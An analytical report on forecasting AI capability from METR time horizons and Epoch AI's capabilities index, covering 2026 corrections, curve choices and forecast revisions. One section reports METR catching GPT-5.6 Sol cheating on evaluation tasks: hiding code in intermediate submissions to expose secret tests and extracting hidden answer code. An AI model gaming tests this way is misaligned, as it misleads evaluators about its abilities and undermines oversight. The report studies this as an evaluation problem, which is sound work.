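METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model on 3 March. The correction lowered the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, from about 14.5 hours to 12. Estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, and those for earlier models changed less (METR, 2026).

METR's program looks for the curve that best fits each model's passes and failures. Until March, it chose the curve with the highest value of

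10 × fit − β²

Here fit measures how probable the observed results are under the curve (the weighted log-likelihood), and β is the curve's steepness. Subtracting β² penalises steep curves. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to avoid extreme estimates, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. METR has changed the 10 to 100,000, so the penalty now has no practical effect.

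A curve that is too shallow makes strong models look better and weak ones look worse. Suppose a strong model passes 75% of two-hour tasks. Its horizon is six hours if β is 1, but 12.5 hours if β is 0.6, because success then falls more slowly as tasks get longer. For a weak model that passes 25% of two-hour tasks, the same change in β reduces the horizon from 40 minutes to 19. METR's penalty changed β much less than this, but in the same direction, so correcting it made the trend slightly less steep.

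Other choices in the statistical model have no clear right answer, and METR found that most reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons further. Fitting a different type of curve would lower them by up to 35%. In one experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though its results had improved, because its few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later.

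A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out those tasks changes most models' horizons by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.5 passed 0–50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR thinks the higher scores probably reflect real skill at this kind of work, so dropping the tasks may hide an actual improvement.

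Errors in the human completion times may matter more. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times probably include many that METR has overestimated, which raises the measured horizons of models that pass them.

METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, recalculating the horizons, and extrapolating back to a suite with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. The errors did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If the adjustment is right, progress in late 2025 and early 2026 was somewhat slower than the chart shows.

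### When a model passes nearly every task

These choices matter most for the best models because the suite has too few tasks they fail. METR needs both passes and failures to locate where a model's success curve crosses 50%. No task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 had already passed some of the hardest.

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours, and β is fixed at 0.6. METR's formula gives these horizons:

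| Tasks passed | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 31 hours |
| 7 | 66 hours |
| 8 | 161 hours |
| 9 | 623 hours |
| 10 | No upper limit |

The sixth pass adds 15 hours to the horizon, but the ninth adds 462. METR's suite also has tasks of other lengths, which help determine the curve, but its estimates are still very sensitive near the top. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed Opus 4.6's original estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Even after the correction, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

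Lee points out that when an ordinary benchmark saturates, progress seems to stop, whereas time horizon estimates become very uncertain, with a range that includes enormous values. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee concludes that this apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical accident.

In its progress report for December to February, METR called version 1.1 "nearly saturated", although it had released that version only in January. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Adding longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. METR still added far longer tasks in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom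 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1 and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the task's secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

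METR calculated the model's horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the choice of rule makes as much difference as 20 months of progress.

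Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit exceeds 11,000 hours.

METR's usual rule is the most sensible one for judging whether a model will do the work as instructed, but it depends on finding the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review them. If they miss some cheating, the 11.3-hour horizon is too high. Prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in the instructions might produce a different horizon.

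METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review.

### Changes to past ECI scores

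Epoch AI estimates all the models and benchmarks in the ECI together, so a new result on one benchmark can change the scores of old models that were tested on it. The table compares Epoch AI's scores using data up to December 2025 with those in its later edition, which uses data from 1 September 2026.

| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
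| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 | 62.9 |

Most frontier models' scores changed by about a point or less, but that was enough to change their order. GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier edition and slightly ahead in the later one. Weak models' scores changed more because fewer results help determine them. Nearly all the revised scores in the table are within the earlier edition's confidence intervals, although Claude Haiku 4.5's is just above its interval.

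The editions also cover different models. The earlier one includes models from before 2023, for which Epoch AI relaxed its usual requirements on the number of benchmark results. Epoch AI found that adding these models barely changed the rankings.

The estimated recent rate of progress barely changed, from 15 points a year in the earlier edition (90% interval 13 to 18) to 14 in the later one. This is partly because the scale fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 20 points apart, so every edition shows a gain of that size between June 2024 and August 2025. If new data showed a smaller real difference between the two models, their scores would stay the same and the rest of the scale would stretch.

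Epoch AI also corrected its method for finding the 2024 acceleration. It had fitted the two parts of its bent line separately and then shifted the second part so that they met. After a reader's suggestion, it fitted both parts together. The estimated date moved from 9 April to 8 April, and the slopes changed by about 0.1 points a year.

### When the horizon reaches a working month

The effect of such revisions on a forecast is easiest to see with a fixed target. If h is the current horizon and D is the doubling time, the wait until models reach a longer horizon is

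D × log₂(target / h)

According to METR's January edition, Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A month of human work is 167 hours, which is about 31 times as long, or roughly five doublings. Models would reach that horizon in September 2028 with a doubling time of 207 days, in September 2027 with 131 days, and in February 2027 with 89 days.

The 207-day doubling time comes from the original paper and the other two come from version 1.1, but the three also cover different periods. The next table separates the effect of the version from the effect of the starting year. Each date in the table is based on that suite's own horizon for Opus 4.5, and the doubling time is in brackets.

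| Models included | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | August 2028 (196 days) | July 2028 (196 days) |
| Since 2023 | March 2028 (165 days) | September 2027 (131 days) |
| Since 2024 | June 2027 (109 days) | February 2027 (89 days) |

For models since 2023, the new suite brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Within version 1.1, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 brings it forward by more than 17 months. Most of the disagreement between these forecasts therefore comes from which models people include, and METR's new tasks did not resolve it. The doubling time is also uncertain even when the version and period are fixed. METR's interval for models since 2023 on version 1.1 is 107 to 161 days, which gives dates from May 2027 to February 2028.

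A revision can change a trend's level, its slope or both. The largest cut in the March correction was 20%. Cutting every horizon by that much would lower the level but not change the slope, so the trend would reach any target about a third of a doubling time later, or six weeks at 131 days per doubling.

A change in slope matters more, as the forecast from o1's horizon showed, and its effect is larger for more distant targets. Increasing the doubling time from 131 to 165 days delays the forecast date for a horizon of one working month by about six months, and for one working year by more than nine. Version 1.1 changed the slope, so it matters more for long forecasts than the March correction does.

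The March correction also lowered the slope slightly, because it affected recent models most. By a rough calculation, a 20% cut at the recent end of the trend would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93. If Opus 4.5's horizon also fell by 20%, models would reach a horizon of one working month at the end of March 2027 instead of in February.

Changing the rule on cheating could matter much more. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon passed 167 hours in June 2026, and the forecast has already come true. Under METR's usual rule, the model was still nearly four doublings short of 167 hours. Changing the rule shifts only the trend's level if all models cheat about equally often, but it changes the slope if newer models cheat more.

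Forecasters had to choose a slope before they knew how these revisions would turn out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR staff member, describes a January forecast of the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours, but the forecaster chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Starting from 320 minutes, version 1.1's doubling times of 131 and 89 days would have given about 45 and 120 hours. Both are well above 16 hours, the most that the suite can reliably measure.

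## Forecasts drawn from the curves, 2025–2026

Anyone who extrapolates a trend has to choose a curve, and every choice depends on an assumption about what causes progress. Most forecasts based on time horizons and the ECI use one of five types of curve, which can fit the same past data but give very different dates.

### Five ways to extend a trend

The simplest form is a constant doubling time. If today's horizon is h₀ and the doubling time is D days, the horizon after t days is

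h₀ × 2^(t/D)

This assumes that computing power, research staff and better methods together sustain the same percentage rate of progress, even if each speeds up or slows down.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. The model behind it gave weight to a doubling time that shrinks. If each doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before, n doublings take

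D × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

In one version, s was 0.1, so each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 131 days, five doublings take 536 days, compared with 655 at a constant pace. Any number of doublings takes less than D/s in total, which is 1,310 days here, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. An infinite horizon makes sense for a model that could do any task at all, but the date depends on s, which is very hard to estimate from a few years of noisy data.

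People who expect doubling times to shrink usually argue that AI will speed up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses a different reason in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). People can rarely split a one-hour task among several workers, but they can split a month-long project, so a model that handles 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them up. Time horizons would then grow faster than exponentially even if the pace of research stayed the same. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

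Another approach is to extend the straight ECI line and convert the result into time horizons. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had tested:

80% horizon = h₀ × 2^((ECI − ECI₀) / 5)

At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 130 days. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, at four hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 5.4 more doublings, or 27 points, which at this rate would happen by about March 2028.

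The conversion assumes that software skill rises in step with the overall index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164. By the five-point rule, Astra's horizon should be 1.3 times as long as Fable 5.1's. But on software benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167, so the same rule would make Fable 5.1's horizon 1.5 times as long as Astra's. The second comparison is probably the better guide because METR's tasks are mostly software.

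A logistic curve has a ceiling, K:

h(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/D))

Here t₀ is the date when the horizon h reaches half the ceiling K. Long before then, the curve is almost exactly the exponential K × 2^((t − t₀)/D). Early data can determine the growth rate but not K and t₀ separately, because doubling K and moving t₀ one doubling time later leaves that exponential unchanged. The logistic curve falls below the exponential by the fraction h/K, so it is only 1% lower when the horizon is 1% of the ceiling.

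In this example, two curves both give a horizon of 12 hours today:

| Doubling times from today | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.5 hours | 1.7 hours |
| −2 | 3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| −1 | 6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| +1 | 24 hours | 21 hours |
| +2 | 48 hours | 35 hours |
| +3 | 96 hours | 52 hours |
| +4 | 192 hours | 69 hours |

The two curves differ by at most 12% over the past period they cover. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so measurements of that quality would be too imprecise to distinguish the curves. The ceiling on percentage scores can't exceed 100%, but nobody knows whether time horizons have a ceiling, or where it would be.

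The last form ties progress to computing power. If the horizon is proportional to C^γ, where C is compute and γ is a constant, its doubling time equals compute's doubling time divided by γ. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue that horizon growth should be proportional to compute growth, since both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025 and spending on compute also pays for the experiments that lead to better methods. Under OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows, their model puts month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation does. The model assumes that AI researchers could not keep progress going without more compute.

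The next table compares forecast dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one working month. Every row starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and a doubling time of 131 days.

| How the trend continues | Date |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | May 2027 |
| Constant doubling time | September 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | October 2027 |
| Compute slows and the doubling time becomes twice as long from 2027 | May 2028 |
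| Logistic, ceiling of 200 hours | August 2028 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | Never |

### METR's month and Cotra's 24 hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, projected that models would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. That period hasn't begun, but we can compare the trend with later measurements. The trend's doubling time of 212 days, applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, gives about three hours for February 2026. METR measured 12 hours that month, which the trend would not have reached until the end of March 2027. Even the lower end of the measurement's interval, 5.3 hours, was more than five months ahead of the trend.

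If horizons had gone back to doubling every 212 days after Opus 4.6, they would reach one month in April 2028, before the projected period begins. The projected dates were therefore probably too late for the measured horizon. The projection also depended on the results carrying over to real software work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post accompanying the paper, said it was unclear how the rapid rise in capabilities corresponds to real-world impact.

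In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, then estimated at 289 minutes, 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 174 days. Forty hours, which Cotra had treated as a fairly extreme outcome, implies about 132 days. That is almost exactly METR's central estimate for models since 2023 on version 1.1, which came out two weeks later.

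She withdrew the forecast in February, after the release of Opus 4.6. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it.

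The new guess implies a doubling time of about 108 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That is well within the range of recent trends, but much slower than the roughly 62-day doubling time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on version 1.1. Version 1.1 can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it can't be used to judge whether 24 or 100 hours was the better forecast. METR's November update, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a better basis for judging both because it has longer tasks.

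### How AI 2027 has done so far

AI Futures graded its scenario early in 2026 and found that the quantities it had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen about 35 months after publication, in March 2028.

Second Thoughts points out that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores, data-centre construction and other things not directly related to real-world capabilities. The estimated uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research, was only 17% of the prediction. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the prediction, though a reply to the essay says revenue has since exceeded it.

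By November, AI Futures assessed uplift very differently. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario.

Yet actual time horizons are well behind the scenario's. According to Naam, AI 2027 has models already completing tasks that take people months, whereas Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. If the estimates of both the speed-up and the horizons are roughly right, AI began to accelerate research at much shorter horizons than the scenario assumed. This is plausible, because most of the help METR found at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant, which doesn't require a model that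 can work alone for months.

Naam argues more generally that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam estimates that, inside AI companies, models complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. Part of this gap arises because a task's length depends on who is timed doing it. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on similar tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between two and seven times.

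Naam also argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks estimated at two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve becomes flatter. This calculation is rough, especially for 80%, which requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks than those measured. But it suggests that Naam's claim of slow growth and the forecasters' claim of fast growth could both be true, at different success rates.

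### AI Futures' forecasts from 2025 to November 2026

AI Futures has revised its dates in both directions:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI better than the best human programmers | March 2027 in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
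| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecast even when they published it. The milestones also differ. An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

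*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes December's later dates largely to the AI Futures Project expecting AI to speed up research less before full automation. The size of that speed-up surprised the group eleven months later. Before then, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the switch to version 1.1 of METR's suite among its reasons for earlier dates. The August update moved the dates only slightly and reported somewhat more confidence in the improved model. Less than three months later, METR published an estimate that even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance.

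Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the judgment needed to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
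| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further speed-up from automation, which the simple extrapolations leave out. It predicts a later date if it must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All these dates assume that companies don't deliberately slow down.

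The agreement between the methods is weaker than it looks, because the first, fourth and fifth rely on recent progress or METR's estimated speed-up, and the other two rely on figures from AI companies or their staff. METR also said that it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3 times, the low end of its range. If AI caused 80% of that, it would have sped up progress by about 1.24 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected for this year, according to thezvi.

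Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate also assumes that the model's structure is sound. If a model assigns a probability below 4% to an outcome that then seems to occur, one of its assumptions may be wrong, and selecting its unusual runs won't correct that. Lifland and colleagues examined possible errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as moving his median forecast from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many forecasters are correcting for having ignored earlier evidence, and that some are now overreacting. The METR report is important evidence, but a three-year shift in a few months is just as much a sign that the earlier forecasts were loosely tied to data.

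### The case for slower growth

Those who expect a slowdown argue that companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as fast as they have. When companies began training reasoning models this way, it used a tiny share of their computing power, so they could increase it tenfold repeatedly at little extra cost. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it and grows tenfold every six months. Its share would reach 5% after six months and 25% after a year, and within another six months it would need more than all the compute available. From then on, it could grow only as fast as total compute. On this view, the fast doublings since 2024 were a temporary boost, and progress should return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027.

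A two-year boost that halved the doubling time from seven months to three and a half would leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, even after the old pace returned.

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare two ways of raising the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Letting the model reason longer took about 100 times as much computing power per question, while reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Ord thinks that much of the recent progress came from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they run the model. A company can raise that cost only until the model is as expensive as the person it would replace.

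Two facts suggest that rising costs won't slow AI progress soon. Kwa and colleagues found that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost, which left plenty of room to spend more. The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. For example, the cost of scoring about 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor of about 400 within a year. Neither fact shows whether the newest abilities will stay affordable. Anders Cairns Woodruff claims, in the title of an analysis listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that AI's improvements "haven't come from it getting less affordable".

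The public index had not shown the expected return to the old pace by September 2026. Extending Epoch AI's line at 14 points a year gives about 165 for the day of Astra's release, and Astra scored 166. Compute growth has not slowed either. In another analysis on 80,000 Hours' list, Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. The compute argument could still hold for later years, when that growth may become too expensive, but its timing has been wrong so far.

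### The case for faster growth

The case for acceleration rests on a feedback loop described by Davidson (2026) in *Updates from METR report*. More capable models do more research, which raises the total research effort and leads to still more capable models. Davidson considers METR's report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating after that point.

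Suppose a gain of one ECI point speeds up research enough to produce k extra points in the next round. If k is 0.5, the extra gains are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total gain, including the original point, approaches two points. AI has then sped up AI research, but the extra gains shrink toward zero. If k is 1.2, each round adds more than the last. We can't tell which case we are in from a large measured speed-up today, because k also depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

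Davidson asks whether the loop would be strong enough with compute held fixed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model excludes that possibility, so much of the disagreement about dates is about how far human or AI researchers can make progress without more experiments. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is evidence against tying progress strictly to training compute. On the other side, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster-growing budgets and other resources could account for a large part of the speed-up, though they do not settle how much AI itself contributed.

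There is good evidence for some acceleration, but much weaker evidence that it will be self-reinforcing. For forecasts of about a year, a constant recent doubling time is a reasonable central estimate, though growth could be faster or slower. Forecasts for 2029 depend far more on which of the five forms is chosen than on any measurement now available.

### Rules for extending a short series

The simplest way to test a forecasting method is to hide the recent data and see whether it would have predicted them. In early 2025, forecasters could choose between METR's long-run doubling time of 212 days and a pace of about four months for models since 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the two give these horizons in minutes:

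| Model | 212 days | Four months | Measured, original suite | Measured, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 101 | 150 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 144 | 278 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 183 | 421 | Not measured | About 720 |

The recent pace predicted the first two results on the original suite almost perfectly, while the long-run pace was much too slow. For February 2025, however, the long-run pace would have given the better forecast. The best ECI score without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, and extending that pace for another year gives about 127. The longer trend of 8 points a year gives about 134. The actual record was o1's 142.7, so the recent pace was about 16 points too low and the long-run pace about 9.

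Since neither slope is always more accurate, a forecast should give weight to both. Averaging growth rates is better than averaging doubling times, because rates add up over time. A doubling every 212 days is 1.7 doublings a year and one every four months is 3, which averages to about 2.4, or one every 155 days. For Opus 4.5, this gives 200 minutes, too low by a factor of about 1.4. In the ECI example, the average of the two slopes misses by 12 points, compared with 8 and 16 for the individual slopes. In both cases, averaging was less accurate than the better slope but more accurate than the worse one.

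Intervals should also allow for revisions to the chart. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, a factor of about 1.23 either way. Moving from the original suite to version 1.1 changed the estimate from 165 days to 131, a factor of 1.26. If the two errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms gives a combined factor of about 1.36 and an interval of 96 to 179 days. This widens the forecast for a one-month horizon from between May 2027 and February 2028 to between March 2027 and May 2028. The adjustment relies on only one observed revision, and a suite with entirely new tasks might change the slope more.

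The widened interval also suggests how far ahead to forecast. At sixteen months past the last data point, or half the length of the series since 2023, the interval's fast and slow ends give horizons that differ by a factor of five. After three years, they differ by a factor of nearly 40. Half the length of the series is therefore a sensible limit for a forecast that uses a single slope. For longer forecasts, a range of causal assumptions is more useful to readers than a date.

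A forecast also needs to specify how it will be judged, including the task suite, the success rate, the treatment of cheating and the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. On the same tasks, it puts the 90% horizon at more like hours or days. Cotra's guess of 100 hours is for less precisely specified tasks, so both forecasts could come true.

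A fair backtest must use the scores that forecasters had at the time. If we grade the four-month pace on version 1.1, its prediction for GPT-5 changes from slightly too high to 30% too low, even though the forecast and the model are the same. Before looking at the hidden results, forecasters should also write down the methods they plan to compare, so that they can't keep trying slopes and starting years until a combination fits.

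## November 2026: longer tasks, judgment tasks and laboratory records

METR (2026) was already working to raise the ceiling of its measurements when it released version 1.1 of its suite in January. It wrote that revising the suite had shown how important it is to define which tasks the chart should cover.

On 20 November, METR published a new chart that includes much longer tasks. Two days earlier, OpenAI published figures on how often coding agents finish the work its researchers give them. The two results seem to contradict each other. On METR's tasks, the best models have a time horizon of about a working week, but OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

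### A horizon of about one working week

The new suite works like the old one, but the added tasks are more open-ended and far longer, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

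Older measurements are consistent with that pace. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes on version 1.1. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release 13 months later, it was about 11 times as long, which means horizons doubled every 3.7 months. This comparison is rough because it mixes two suites, but it shows no sign that growth had slowed by September.

The human times are the weak point. Faisal reports that most of the times in the new suite are estimates, and METR had already said that it probably overestimated many of the longest tasks in version 1.1. If the tasks listed at 40 hours take people only 20, and the times for shorter tasks are right, the doubling time since GPT-5 is 5.2 months instead of 3.7. In the title of METR's update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

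Ajeya Cotra's original median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was clearly too low, since Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours could still prove right. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in early September would become about 85 hours by the end of December, but the starting estimate of "about a work week" is too imprecise to tell whether a model will pass 100.

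At the same pace, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in April 2027, between version 1.1's dates of February and September 2027. If the true horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is 5.2 months, the date moves to around the end of 2027. An error of a factor of two in the longest human times would therefore delay the forecast by more than eight months.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

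METR also gave the models judgment tasks from AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar is a minimum standard and METR has a higher one for evaluations it would use.

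We need a human comparison to know how bad a result of zero useful designs is. Maintainers who reviewed code for METR would have merged only 68% of the human fixes that their own projects had already accepted. Researchers presumably also discard many of their colleagues' ideas for evaluations. If METR's staff would use one human design in ten, a model could do as well as people and still have nothing accepted in a small sample.

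In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result matters because developers may need AI judges to train models on judgment tasks. The Center for AI Safety's judge was too generous with freelance projects, and METR's result suggests that models are also less reliable than people at judging some written arguments, even though reading them requires no special software.

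These tests show that models are behind people on some judgment tasks, but they don't show how fast the gap is closing. Faisal writes that AI is improving "far slower" at such work than at tasks with checkable answers. The evidence for that is thin. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year can't be compared with a doubling time, because the scale has no units. METR also included only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects that trends on them will remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist newly appointed at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

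### The work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's figures come from real work instead of a test. In September, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It sorted its agents' activity using a framework from Epoch AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists the framework's six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. The agents' contributions to every phase grew between January and August, but they rarely did high-level planning.

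For the success rates, OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it. These are the figures that OpenAI published in November, with the growth in the odds of success added:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 |

METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI counts whatever tasks its researchers requested that month. OpenAI's tasks are therefore realistic, with the missing background and vague instructions of ordinary work, but October's tasks differ from March's. Task length and success are both estimated, so an error in either can change a rate.

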